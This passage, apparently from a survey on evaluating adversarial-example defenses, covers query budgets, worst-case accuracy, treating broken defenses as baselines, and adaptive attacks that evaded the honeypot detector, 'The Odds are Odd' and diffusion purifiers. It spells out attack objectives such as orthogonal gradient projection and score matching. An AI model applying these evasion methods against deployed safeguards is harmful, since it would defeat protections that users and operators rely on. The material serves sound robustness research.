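*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead equalizes the computation used to attack each defense, counting every forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Each defense gets the same total number of queries, divided among a varied set of attacks. The attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, and the researchers keep the smallest one found for each image. This gives the measured accuracy at every perturbation size at once. They chose the attacks and their shares of the budget on 17 models, then tested that combination on 13 others, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

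The query budgets are nested, so extra queries can never raise a defense's curve. Researchers can therefore reject a new defense after only 4,000 queries if it already lies below the old defense's result after all 12,000. In Scionis and colleagues' example, the new defense was a network trained against three kinds of perturbation limit, and the old one was trained against ℓ∞ changes only. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the new defense kept 36.0% after 4,000 queries and the old one kept 66.7% after 12,000.

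Scionis and colleagues conclude that the candidate is less robust at every perturbation size. But both curves are only upper bounds on robustness, and a different attack could lower the established defense's curve further. The test therefore shows only that the candidate has not demonstrated an improvement, which is reason enough to stop testing it. A candidate that stays above the established defense has passed only a preliminary test and still needs to be tested with the full budget.

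Equal budgets can also be unfair if they are too small. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense does not become more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. But with a small budget, the slower attack may not finish, and the defense looks more robust than it is. The budget has to be large enough for the attack to converge on both models. To check this, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack does not succeed more often.

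A count of queries also leaves out the work of designing an attack. Scionis and colleagues' set contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it does not faithfully measure defenses that hide their gradients or have non-differentiable components. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-winners-take-all succeeded because they had first plotted the loss and seen why ordinary PGD failed, and no number of queries with standard attacks would have replaced that step.

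A practical compromise is to report two figures for each defense: its accuracy under a common set of attacks and the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. Suppose the new defense scores 60% on both, while the old one scores 50% under the common attacks and 30% under an adaptive attack by outsiders. The new paper can report a ten-point lead under the common attacks. It should not report a 30-point lead until somebody has attacked the new defense with similar care, and even the ten-point lead may disappear if the new defense masks its gradients.

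### One accuracy from several attacks

Testing a defense with several attacks gives several accuracies, and researchers need to combine them into one. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. For n images x_i with true classes y_i, a model f and a set S of attacks, the accuracy is

(1/n) · Σ_i min_(a ∈ S) 1[ f(a(x_i)) = y_i ].

Here a(x_i) is the altered image that attack a produces, and 1[…] equals 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds. S should include the "attack" that changes nothing, so that mistakes on clean images also count.

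A common alternative is to calculate the accuracy under each attack separately and report the lowest. This can never be lower than the per-image figure, and it can be much higher. An invented example with ten images shows how it can reverse a comparison:

| Images still classified correctly | Under attack X | Under attack Y | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Defense B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

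Defense A scores higher than defense B under each attack, and its lower score of 6 beats B's lower score of 5. But X fools A on three images and Y fools it on four different ones, so an attacker who tries both succeeds on seven out of ten, and A's score drops to 3. The four images on which X fools B are among the five on which Y does, so B still scores 5 when the attacker tries both, which makes A the weaker defense.

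In theory, reporting a defense's accuracy under the strongest single attack, rather than under all attacks combined image by image, can overstate its accuracy by almost 100 percentage points. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), which describes a tool for combining attacks this way, gives the example of n attacks that each fool the model on a different one of n images. With 100 images, accuracy is 99% under the strongest single attack and 0% under the combination.

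Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack usually comes close to the per-image figure. Croce and Hein found this for Madry and colleagues' network, where the best single attack left 44.28% accuracy and the combination left 44.04%. The gap was wider for some other models, such as 29.10% against 26.93% for another of Wang and Zhang's networks. A two-point difference matters little when a defense has collapsed, but it is as large as many claimed improvements.

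Averaging over attacks is worse than either method, because an attacker will use whichever attack works. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform* (2019) objects that DeepSec, a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses, averaged results over attacks and even over different threat models. In *INSEP* (2026), which compares defenses for language models, using the worst attack instead of the average lowered one baseline's score by 58% and the new method's by 7%.

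When a defense has random components, the best result from many attacks could be due to luck. Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered image that does best on average over repeated runs. Croce and Hein similarly chose, for each image, the attack that performed best on average over five runs.

### Matching the conditions

Two accuracies are comparable only if the dataset, the type of perturbation limit and its size all match. Scionis and colleagues' results show how much the type matters. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, their network trained against three kinds of limit was much less accurate than the ℓ∞ network. Under an ℓ1 limit of 12, which restricts the sum of all the changes to an image, its accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 7.8% for the ℓ∞ network.

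Changing the size of the limit can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the same three-limit network had 58.9% accuracy and another network had 70.3%, but their order reversed at larger limits. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten different ℓ2 limits, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of this movement may come from very small or very large limits, where many models have similar accuracies and a few images can change the order. A curve of accuracy against perturbation size lets readers judge this. Tiny differences in the limit should have little effect on the ranking, though Croce and Hein list results at 0.031 separately from those at 8/255, which is about 1% larger.

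Papers also differ in which images they count. The 32.8% accuracy originally reported for random resizing and padding included only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 40 of those 80 correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 40% on all the images and 50% on those 80. The attacks being compared must also have the same goal. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the network confuse two breeds of dog. But a defense that resists targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones.

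Architecture and training data affect the result independently of the method. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network, trained with additional images, had 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255. It was 15.5 points ahead of Madry and colleagues' network, but only 6.1 points ahead of a network that Rice and colleagues had trained with PGD and without additional images. Even that gap may partly reflect differences in architecture, so the baseline has to match in both architecture and training data.

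Papers also need to report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, because the two can rank networks differently. Rice and colleagues' network had 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.34% on clean images. Another network was less accurate under AutoAttack, at 49.25%, but more accurate on clean images, at 87.03%.

### Copying a figure or running the code again

Copying a published accuracy takes little work, and the number describes the exact network that the designers built. But it was measured with the original attack, test images and way of counting. Running the old defense again lets researchers use the same conditions and attacks for both methods, but they may build a weaker version of the old defense without noticing, or attack it wrongly. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform* argues that the platform's reimplementations of both attacks and defenses are fundamentally flawed, and that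 its results greatly misrepresent how well those attacks and defenses work.

Researchers who rebuild an earlier defense can check their copy by first reproducing the published result with the original attack. Athalye and colleagues did this with thermometer encoding, matching the published accuracy under the designers' attack before they ran their own. The match makes it unlikely that a badly built copy caused their much lower result. If a copy falls well short of the published accuracy under the original attack, the researchers need to find out why before they use it as a baseline.

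Retraining a defense produces a different network, even with the original code, so an upper bound measured on one does not strictly apply to the other. A paper should therefore specify whether it tested the original or a retrained copy. Croce and Hein used the original models where they could get them from public sources or the designers, and otherwise retrained them with the designers' code. Their comparison leaves out several defenses whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If designers with weak defenses were less likely to respond, the comparison makes the field look better than it is.

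Athalye and colleagues ran into the same problem earlier, in their ICLR 2018 study. Only four of the nine methods had complete source code available when they wrote the paper. For PixelDefend, they replaced the original generative network with a newer, related one because a trained copy was available. This substitute is reasonable for testing the idea, but the result is not exactly the published defense.

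To avoid such substitutes, Carlini and colleagues want designers to release the trained model they evaluated, along with a one-line command that runs the complete defense on an input. They point out that designers usually write code to run large evaluations fast, while an outsider first needs code that is simple and correct. Later researchers can also test the released model with attacks that did not exist when the paper came out, and lower its reported figure without arguing over whether they rebuilt the defense properly.

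## Whether a broken defense belongs in the comparison

Researchers have to decide whether to include a broken defense in a comparison before they look up its corrected accuracy. The 2019 guidelines seem to give two answers. The checklist tells researchers who compare their method with prior work to "ensure it has not been broken", which sounds like an instruction to leave broken defenses out. But the passage explaining that entry contains the rule about reporting corrected figures, and that rule applies only if the defense stays in.

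The two instructions are compatible if the checklist entry means that researchers should find out whether a defense has been broken before they rely on it. They would then not use a completely broken defense as the standard to beat, and would give the corrected accuracy of any broken defense they mention. This is an interpretation, because Carlini and colleagues do not explain how the two instructions fit together. Other checklist entries support it, because researchers could hardly follow them while ignoring broken defenses. Under one entry, researchers should try attacks similar to those that defeated similar defenses, and under another, they should test any new attack on defenses known to be broken.

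A break does not necessarily disqualify a defense from the comparison. In the guidelines' example, a defense's accuracy falls from 99% to 80%, which may still be the best available. A new method with 70% accuracy would look like an advance only if the paper left out the older defense.

### Leaving broken defenses out

A completely broken defense is no more robust than an undefended network, so beating it adds no evidence beyond beating the undefended network. A table in which a new defense beats five others looks more impressive than a table in which it beats one, even if four of the five have zero accuracy under attack. Rebuilding old defenses also takes time that the researchers could spend attacking their own.

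This argument works for complete breaks but not for partial ones. The energy-based defense that Croce and colleagues attacked kept 33.7% accuracy, while the same network had 0% without the defense, so the designers of a similar defense need to compare theirs with it.

Omitting a well-known defense can also mislead readers, including reviewers, who remember its original claim and have not heard of the break. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimates that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences at the time each received between 50 and 100 defense papers, too many for the number of qualified reviewers. A reviewer from another specialty might reasonably ask why a paper claiming 55% accuracy omits a defense that once claimed 90%. One line giving the defense's corrected accuracy and naming the attack can answer that question.

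### Including them at their corrected accuracy

Papers proposing defenses that were later broken still circulate with their original numbers, so a reader may first learn from a table of corrected figures that an old result no longer holds. The table also shows which approaches researchers have already tried.

However, rows of near-zero scores make a new defense look better. Suppose a new defense scores 58%, adversarial training scores 53%, and three broken defenses score 0%, 0% and 5%. Only the five-point lead over adversarial training matters, but readers can easily miss it beside leads of more than 50 points. The broken defenses have also faced stronger attacks than the new one. A paper can avoid both problems by listing the broken defenses in a separate part of the table, naming the attack that broke each one, and claiming no improvement over them.

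### Including them under their original tests

Some researchers include a broken defense because it resembles their own, and test both with the same fixed attacks. This keeps the conditions equal. An adaptive attack built for one defense often cannot run on the other, so fixed attacks may be the only ones that apply to both.

*Attack as Defense* (2021) makes this argument. It introduces a detector that judges an image by how much effort it takes to attack, and compares it with two baselines. One baseline was the most effective on MNIST of ten earlier detectors, apparently the ten that Carlini and Wagner had bypassed in 2017. The attacker in this comparison did not know that any detector was in use. The designers then tried adaptive attacks on their own detector but not on the baselines, because such attacks are usually designed for one specific defense.

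That is true, but if the ten detectors are the same, somebody had already designed the attack on the baseline, and the paper could have quoted the result. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker only to expose the weakest detectors. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and asked other researchers not to cite their paper to justify this kind of test.

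A comparison under fixed attacks can make a broken defense look almost as strong as a new one. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector known as the honeypot or trapdoor defense and compared it with three older detectors under six fixed attacks. On CIFAR-10, the honeypot defense caught 97% of the adversarial examples on average, and LID, which Athalye and colleagues had broken in 2018, caught 90%. Shan and colleagues also reran one of the attacks with a setting that makes it look for images the network misclassifies with high confidence, an already known weakness of LID. LID then caught fewer than 2% of the adversarial examples on each of the four datasets, while the honeypot defense still caught at least 97%.

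The second test is much more informative because it uses the older defense's known weakness. A paper can include results from the original kind of test, but only beside the corrected ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points out that SABRE's designers compared it with ME-Net, a similar defense they knew was broken, but neither mentioned the break nor tried a similar attack.

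### Uses of a broken defense outside the ranking

A broken defense can serve as a positive control, a model known to be vulnerable that researchers use to check that an attack works. Suppose researchers design a new attack for their own defense, and the defense keeps 60% accuracy. Either the defense is fairly robust or the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that would never work on any model, so they recommend running a new attack on a defense known to be broken or on a model built to be insecure. If earlier attacks reduced the broken defense to 0% accuracy and the new one leaves it at 50%, the new attack is faulty.

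A broken defense that shares a component with the new one is a better control than an undefended network, which almost any gradient attack can beat. If the new defense rounds its inputs, for example, the control should too, so that the attack has to get past the same obstacle. Failure to break the control is strong evidence that the attack is too weak, but success does not prove that it is strong enough, because the new defense may interfere with gradients in some other way.

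A broken defense also belongs in the experiments if the new method is built on it. Researchers need to test the old and new parts separately and together, under an attack at least as strong as the one that broke the old part. Otherwise, the new part may seem to add robustness when it only stops that particular attack.

A break can also reveal a weakness in a mechanism that several defenses share. DARCY, a defense for text classifiers, borrowed the honeypot idea from an earlier defense for images. It uses the idea to catch universal triggers, which are words that make a classifier err when an attacker adds them to a text. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) introduces an attack that chooses triggers so that the altered texts look like ordinary ones at the layer the detector examines. The attack cut DARCY's detection rate by at least 40.8%. An attack on the original image defense had used much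 the same idea three years earlier.

A method may also remain partly effective against a weaker attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests several defenses against attackers who cannot see inside the model, and reports each result as a gain or loss relative to the undefended network. Ensemble Diversity, whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0% with white-box access, gained only 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points in one set of these tests, even though the attacker was weaker. BUZz-8 gained 47 points under one of the attacks but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Reporting results relative to the undefended network makes both the small gain and the lost accuracy easy to see.

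Carlini wants conferences to accept more defenses with restricted threat models and modest claims. He thinks reviewers favour papers that claim excellent results against every kind of attacker, and that such claims are basically always wrong. A defense whose broad claim failed could therefore still be a reasonable baseline under a narrower threat model, provided someone has tested it properly there.

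Breaking a defense also does not show that the technique behind it is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say this about the thirteen defenses they attacked, and allow that some versions of the techniques may improve robustness. They wanted to find out whether the original tests had been adequate, so they did not try to reduce every defense's accuracy to 0%. But they add that anyone who claims a technique works has to support the claim with a strong adaptive attack. A new paper may therefore revive a broken idea, but it cannot cite their allowance as evidence that it works.

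### The honeypot defense

It can be hard to decide whether a defense counts as broken when its designers change it in response to an attack, as happened with the honeypot defense. Most defenses try to remove a network's weaknesses, but this one deliberately adds some. The designers train the network to assign a chosen class to any image that contains a specific faint pattern, which they call a trapdoor. An attacker looking for a small change that produces that class should then find something resembling the trapdoor, because such a change is the easiest to find.

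The detector recognizes such images by their activations, which are the numbers that the network computes internally. Let h(x) be the activations for image x at one layer, and φ their average over images that contain the trapdoor. The detector rejects x if

h(x) · φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖) > τ,

where τ is a threshold. The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

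Shan and colleagues reported that, when the network had trapdoors for every class, their detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples while rejecting 5% of clean images. This held for six attacks and four datasets, although their comparison table rounds some results. They also tried adaptive attacks. In one, they removed the trapdoors from a copy of the network and attacked the copy, but the resulting images rarely fooled the original.

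After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense, and the designers gave him their code. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) measures the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The designers had claimed at least 0.97 against existing attacks at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

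Carlini first used a single loss that rewarded fooling the classifier and penalized resembling the trapdoor. A weight of 5 on the penalty was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 worked. After 100 steps, the AUC was 0.46. The designers had used the same formula in one of their own adaptive attacks without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. He had also used this kind of loss against earlier detectors. If the designers had run their attack on one of those detectors as a positive control, they might have discovered that something was wrong with the attack.

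His second attack pursued one goal at a time. If the classifier was already wrong, the attack changed the image to look less suspicious. If the classifier was still right, the attack tried to fool it without making the image more suspicious. Let g_x be the gradient of the classification loss and g_d the gradient of the similarity to the trapdoor. The attack moved in the direction

d = g_x − ((g_x · g_d) / ‖g_d‖²) g_d,

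which is g_x with the part that lies along g_d removed. Since d · g_d = 0, a small enough step in this direction leaves the similarity almost unchanged. The AUC fell to 0.02, and at a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones. An attacker who did not know φ could estimate it by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples, and this also broke the defense. The whole attack took two and a half hours, from first looking at the code.

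Shan and colleagues described the break in the final version of their paper and changed the defense. They computed the similarity from a random selection of neurons and also tried several trapdoors per class. For an attacker who knew the signature, using only 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate on MNIST from nearly 90% to 40%. They called these results preliminary and asked for more work on both defenses and attacks. Carlini did not test the amended version.

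At the end of 2020, the original version was broken, and nobody outside the project had published an attack on the amended one. A paper quoting the 94% detection rate would have used a figure that the honeypot paper itself had superseded. But the evidence did not support calling the whole defense broken. A fair comparison would have listed the two versions separately, with the designers' preliminary result for the amended one. That result was modest, because an attack not designed for the random selection still succeeded four times in ten.

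Two later attacks filled most of this gap. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed Carlini's second attack into a general method and used it on four detectors. They say the honeypot defense includes random neuron selection, and they call all four detectors previously unbroken. Carlini was a co-author, so they presumably meant the amended version. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.01 and a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, their attack succeeded every time, while the success rate originally reported was 2%.

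Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the designers' trained networks to different software, which could have damaged the detector. To check that it still worked, they tested it on the fast gradient sign method, an attack it should catch, and it did so with an AUC of 0.994. The designers also confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded their detector. The paper reports different attack success rates for a detector that rejects half of all clean images. The text gives a rate above 99.9%, while the results table gives 92% to 93% for the better attack. At either rate, the defense fails even with a threshold too strict for practical use.

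He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, used a different attack that needed only black-box access. They made the activations of each adversarial image resemble those of clean images from the target class and differ from those of images the detector had already caught. They reported that the attack worked against different configurations and variants of the defense. After these two results, a new paper could reasonably treat both versions as broken.

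### Treatment by kind of break

Designers seldom deny that an attack on their defense works. Of the thirteen groups that Tramèr and colleagues contacted, twelve acknowledged that the attacks were effective and one did not reply. Disputes are more likely to be about which version of a defense counts. There is a similar doubt about whether the attacked version matches the original if the attackers rebuilt the defense themselves, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend.

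The 2019 guidelines do not give separate rules for all these cases, so the treatments below are inferences from the arguments above.

| Kind of break | Treatment in a new paper |
|---|---|
| Complete: accuracy falls to about that of the network without the defense | Leave it out of the ranking, or list it separately at its corrected accuracy and name the attack. Use it as a positive control if it resembles the new method. |
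| Partial: some of the added robustness remains | Keep it in the ranking at its corrected accuracy, next to its base network. If it is still among the most robust defenses, the new method has to beat it. |
| Outside the threat model | Keep it as a baseline within its stated threat model, at the lowest accuracy measured there. Mention the outside attack as a limit on its usefulness. |
| Disputed: the designers contest the attack or have changed the defense | List each version separately and say who tested it. Attack the latest version, or claim no clear win over it. |
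| One implementation only | Say which implementation failed. Run the attack on the original model if it is available, and otherwise treat the result as a warning about the method. |

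## Testing a new defense against the attacks that broke its predecessors

Designers can test a new defense with the attacks that broke earlier defenses of the same kind. This often takes little work, because researchers who break defenses tend to publish their code, as Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. did. If an old attack works, the new defense is broken. If it fails, the new defense may be robust, or it may differ from the old one only in a detail the attack depended on.

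### Why passing proves little

Carlini uses a simple cipher to explain the problem. Suppose a designer encrypts messages by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that a becomes n. Anyone can read the messages by moving the letters back 13 places. The designer responds by changing the shift to 14. The old attack now produces gibberish, but the cipher is just as insecure, because the attacker only has to move the letters back 14 places. The designer could go on to try any of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways of scrambling the alphabet, and none would be secure.

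A new defense must still resist the old attack, or it would be as useless as a new cipher that can be broken by shifting each letter 13 places. But Carlini pointed out in 2018 that well over half of some 200 defense papers already described methods that resisted existing attacks, so one more such method was no advance. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust.

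One of the thirteen defenses they studied resembles the change from 13 to 14. An early defense was based on the idea that random noise easily changes a network's prediction for an adversarial example. He, Li and Song broke it in 2018. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a 2019 paper by Hu and colleagues, kept the noise test and added a second test, which counted the gradient steps needed to push an image into a different class and rejected the image if there were too many. The second test would have stopped the 2018 attack, because that attack's adversarial examples lay too far from the boundary between classes.

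Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that would pass both tests. They first made an adversarial example x′ that the network classified with high confidence, then searched the line between it and the original image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x, with α between 0 and 1.

If a point on the line resisted noise but lay too far from the boundary, the search moved closer to the boundary, and if the point lay too close, the search moved back. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% and the detector caught none of the attacks.

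### Carrying an attack over to a new defense

A useful test keeps what made an old attack work and rebuilds the rest of the attack for the new defense. The following procedure combines Carlini's advice with Tramèr and colleagues' approach.

Designers can begin by listing the parts of their defense meant to stop an attacker, such as a clean-up step, random noise or a detection rule, and looking for earlier defenses that relied on the same mechanism. These earlier defenses may not look similar. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that seemed to illustrate different ideas, and only later found that some could fail in similar ways. For example, k-winners-take-all and a defense based on a new training loss look unrelated, but both had misleading gradients for a similar reason.

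Designers of a new defense need to find the attack that broke each earlier defense and why that defense failed. The earlier defense may have had a component with no usable gradient, made random choices that its own designers' attack ignored, or used a detector that their attack did not properly target. Papers on attacks do not always make the cause clear. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier attack papers typically showed only the final, successful attack, leaving out how the attackers found it and what else they had tried.

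As a positive control, the designers should then run the old attack on the old defense and reproduce the published break. When they port the attack to the new defense, some of it usually has to change. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on several defenses, with different stand-ins. For image compression they used the identity function, but that would not work for thermometer encoding. With l levels, entry k in the encoding of a colour value x is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. Athalye and colleagues replaced each of these jumps with the ramp

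min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which rises smoothly once x passes k/l and so has a gradient that the attack can follow. A researcher who copied the identity function from one attack to the other would have ported the code and lost the idea.

The ported attack has to run until it stops improving. Carlini recommends using at least 1,000 iterations at first and trying at least ten random starting points. A plot of the success rate against the number of iterations should level off. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, he had always seen attacks converge in under 1,000 iterations.

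If the attack still fails, the designers have to find out whether the defense or the attack is responsible. If the attack is working properly, its success rate should rise as the perturbation limit grows, and trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit should not turn up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Unexpected differences between attacks are also worth investigating. In Hu and colleagues' paper, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss function and over 32% of the time with another, although the two success rates usually differ by only a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out the sign function from the PGD step. Without the sign function, the attack barely changed the input wherever the gradient was small.

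Knowing why an attack fails makes it possible to redesign it. Tramèr and colleagues' first attack on this detector tried 1,000 points on the line between the original image and the adversarial example. The attack sometimes failed, and it was slow because the detector itself runs PGD on every image. They found that the point they needed could lie less than a ten-thousandth of the way along the line, so they switched to a binary search.

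### The study of thirteen defenses

The best evidence that running older attacks is not enough comes from a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues. They report that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and that each clearly illustrated some concept. If two defenses used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the study included only one.

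"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) circumvents all thirteen defenses it examines using existing techniques, and concludes that the problem lay in how the defenses' designers had used those techniques. Designers commonly reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how to change it for their own. Others wrote an attack specifically for their defense but gave it a poor objective.

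The test of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, was careful but used a poor objective. This defense has one detector for each class, trained to accept images of that class and reject altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier assigns the image to a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects it. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers seemed to have done everything right, and at first expected the defense to hold.

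The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But if the classifier calls a cat a ship, only the ship detector matters, and the attack might have been raising the truck detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In another version of the defense, where the detectors also choose the class, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

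Neither version's accuracy fell to 0%, so Tramèr and colleagues had to decide when to stop. They gave several reasons to think a better attack would gain little: the defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, their attack was simple too, and doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. A designer whose defense survives a ported attack could give the same kind of evidence.

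The thirteen defenses were not a random sample, so we cannot infer from the study what share of all defenses would fail. But independent reviewers had found each paper sound enough to accept at a leading conference, and Tramèr and colleagues report on every defense they initially selected, whatever the result. They sort their techniques into six themes, and the most common, attacking the complete defense or something close to it, applied to only seven of the thirteen. A standard test based on any one of the successful attacks would have missed many of the other failures.

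In their conclusion, Tramèr and colleagues regard tests against prior attacks, including adaptive ones, "only as a useful sanity check". They urge researchers not to use the paper's attacks as templates, and to focus evaluations solely on new adaptive attacks, with results for non-adaptive ones in an appendix. This is compatible with the 2019 guidelines, which recommend trying attacks that broke similar defenses, because Tramèr and colleagues allow designers to use earlier techniques where they fit. They object to running an old attack unchanged and treating its failure as evidence of robustness.

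### The right technique with the wrong objective

*The Odds are Odd*, the detector that looks for shifts in class scores under noise, shows how an attack can include the technique that broke earlier defenses and still fail. Let z(x)_i be the score for class i and y the class that the network predicts. For every other class i, the detector calculates

Δ_i = (z(x)_y − z(x)_i) − E[ z(x + δ)_y − z(x + δ)_i ],

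where δ is random noise and E means the average over many draws. The first term is the lead of the predicted class over class i without noise, and the second is its average lead with noise. The detector rejects the image if noise removes too much of the lead over any class.

The designers knew that a randomized defense calls for EOT, so they combined it with PGD. This attack did better than PGD alone, but its success rate stayed low, and they claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. An invented example shows why EOT was not enough. Suppose the detector rejects an image if it loses more than 3 points of its lead:

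| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Smallest change that fools the network | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Matched to a clean image's scores, with EOT | 6 | 5 | 1 |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between classes, so noise easily pushes the image back. PGD's objective rewards confidence, so it goes far past the boundary and gives the predicted class an abnormally large lead over the others when no noise is added. EOT helps that lead survive noise, but PGD's objective still increases the lead without noise, so the gap between the leads with and without noise remains suspicious.

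Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and searched for an altered image x′ that minimized

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

This objective alone reduced detection to 17%, and applying EOT to it reduced detection to 0%. The new objective therefore accounted for most of the drop in detection, although both changes were necessary to evade the detector completely. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

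Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the score-matching attack would probably not work against the detector on an adversarially trained network, because such networks make it hard to match the scores of an image from another class. They leave the search for a better attack as an exercise.

### Input purification from 2018 to 2026

Researchers have returned to input purification several times, each time with a better component. A purifier passes each image through a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to try to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Designers can add a purifier to an existing classifier without retraining it. The table lists five purification defenses. All the results are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255, except those for Defense-GAN, which its designers tested on MNIST.

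| Defense | Claimed accuracy | Had the designers tried the earlier attack? | Later attack | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | No, they considered an end-to-end attack impractical | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | 96% | BPDA did not exist yet | BPDA, then a search of the generator's inputs with EOT | 55%, then 3% |
| DiffPure | 70.6% | Yes, BPDA with EOT left 81.4% | PGD with EOT and better gradients | 46.8% |
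| GDMP | 75.6% | Yes, the claim rests on BPDA | PGD with EOT and better gradients | 24.1% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.7% | They ran adaptive attacks, but with faulty gradients | AutoAttack with corrected gradients | 25.8% by majority vote |

By 2018, Carlini and Wagner had computed gradients through the whole system to break some defenses that process the image before classifying it. PixelDefend's designers considered such an attack but dismissed it. They reasoned that the gradients would vanish on the way back through the purifier's many steps, and that the attack would require a great deal of computation. BPDA avoided both problems by leaving the purifier out of the backward pass.

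#### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which replaced the older generative models with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure adds some noise to the incoming image x,

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε,

and then runs the diffusion model to remove it. Here ε is random noise, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t increases. Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much destroys the content of the image. Nie and colleagues proved that, as noise increases, the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart. The theorem covers only the step that adds noise, though, and an attacker can also exploit the steps that remove it.

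The tests in the DiffPure paper took account of how earlier defenses were broken. The paper used EOT with 20 random draws, ran BPDA, and listed the corrected accuracies of two earlier purifiers, 9% for PixelDefend and 15% for ME-Net. It also criticized earlier purification papers for avoiding attacks with full gradients. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so the paper used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture trained without extra data.

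BPDA left DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy, almost 11 points more than AutoAttack did, which suggested that BPDA was poorly suited to DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. The identity function approximates blurring or JPEG compression reasonably well, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the condition that made BPDA work against older purifiers no longer held.

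#### Better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a problem with DiffPure's other gradients, which come from the adjoint method. This method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They approximated the purifier with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This shorter process fits in memory, so they could compute gradients directly through it. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the new ones. The second figure is 18 points below the accuracy of the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had appeared to beat.

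The measured accuracy depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradients. With AutoAttack instead of PGD with EOT, it was 63.60%. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, and computing gradients through the full purification process where memory allows.

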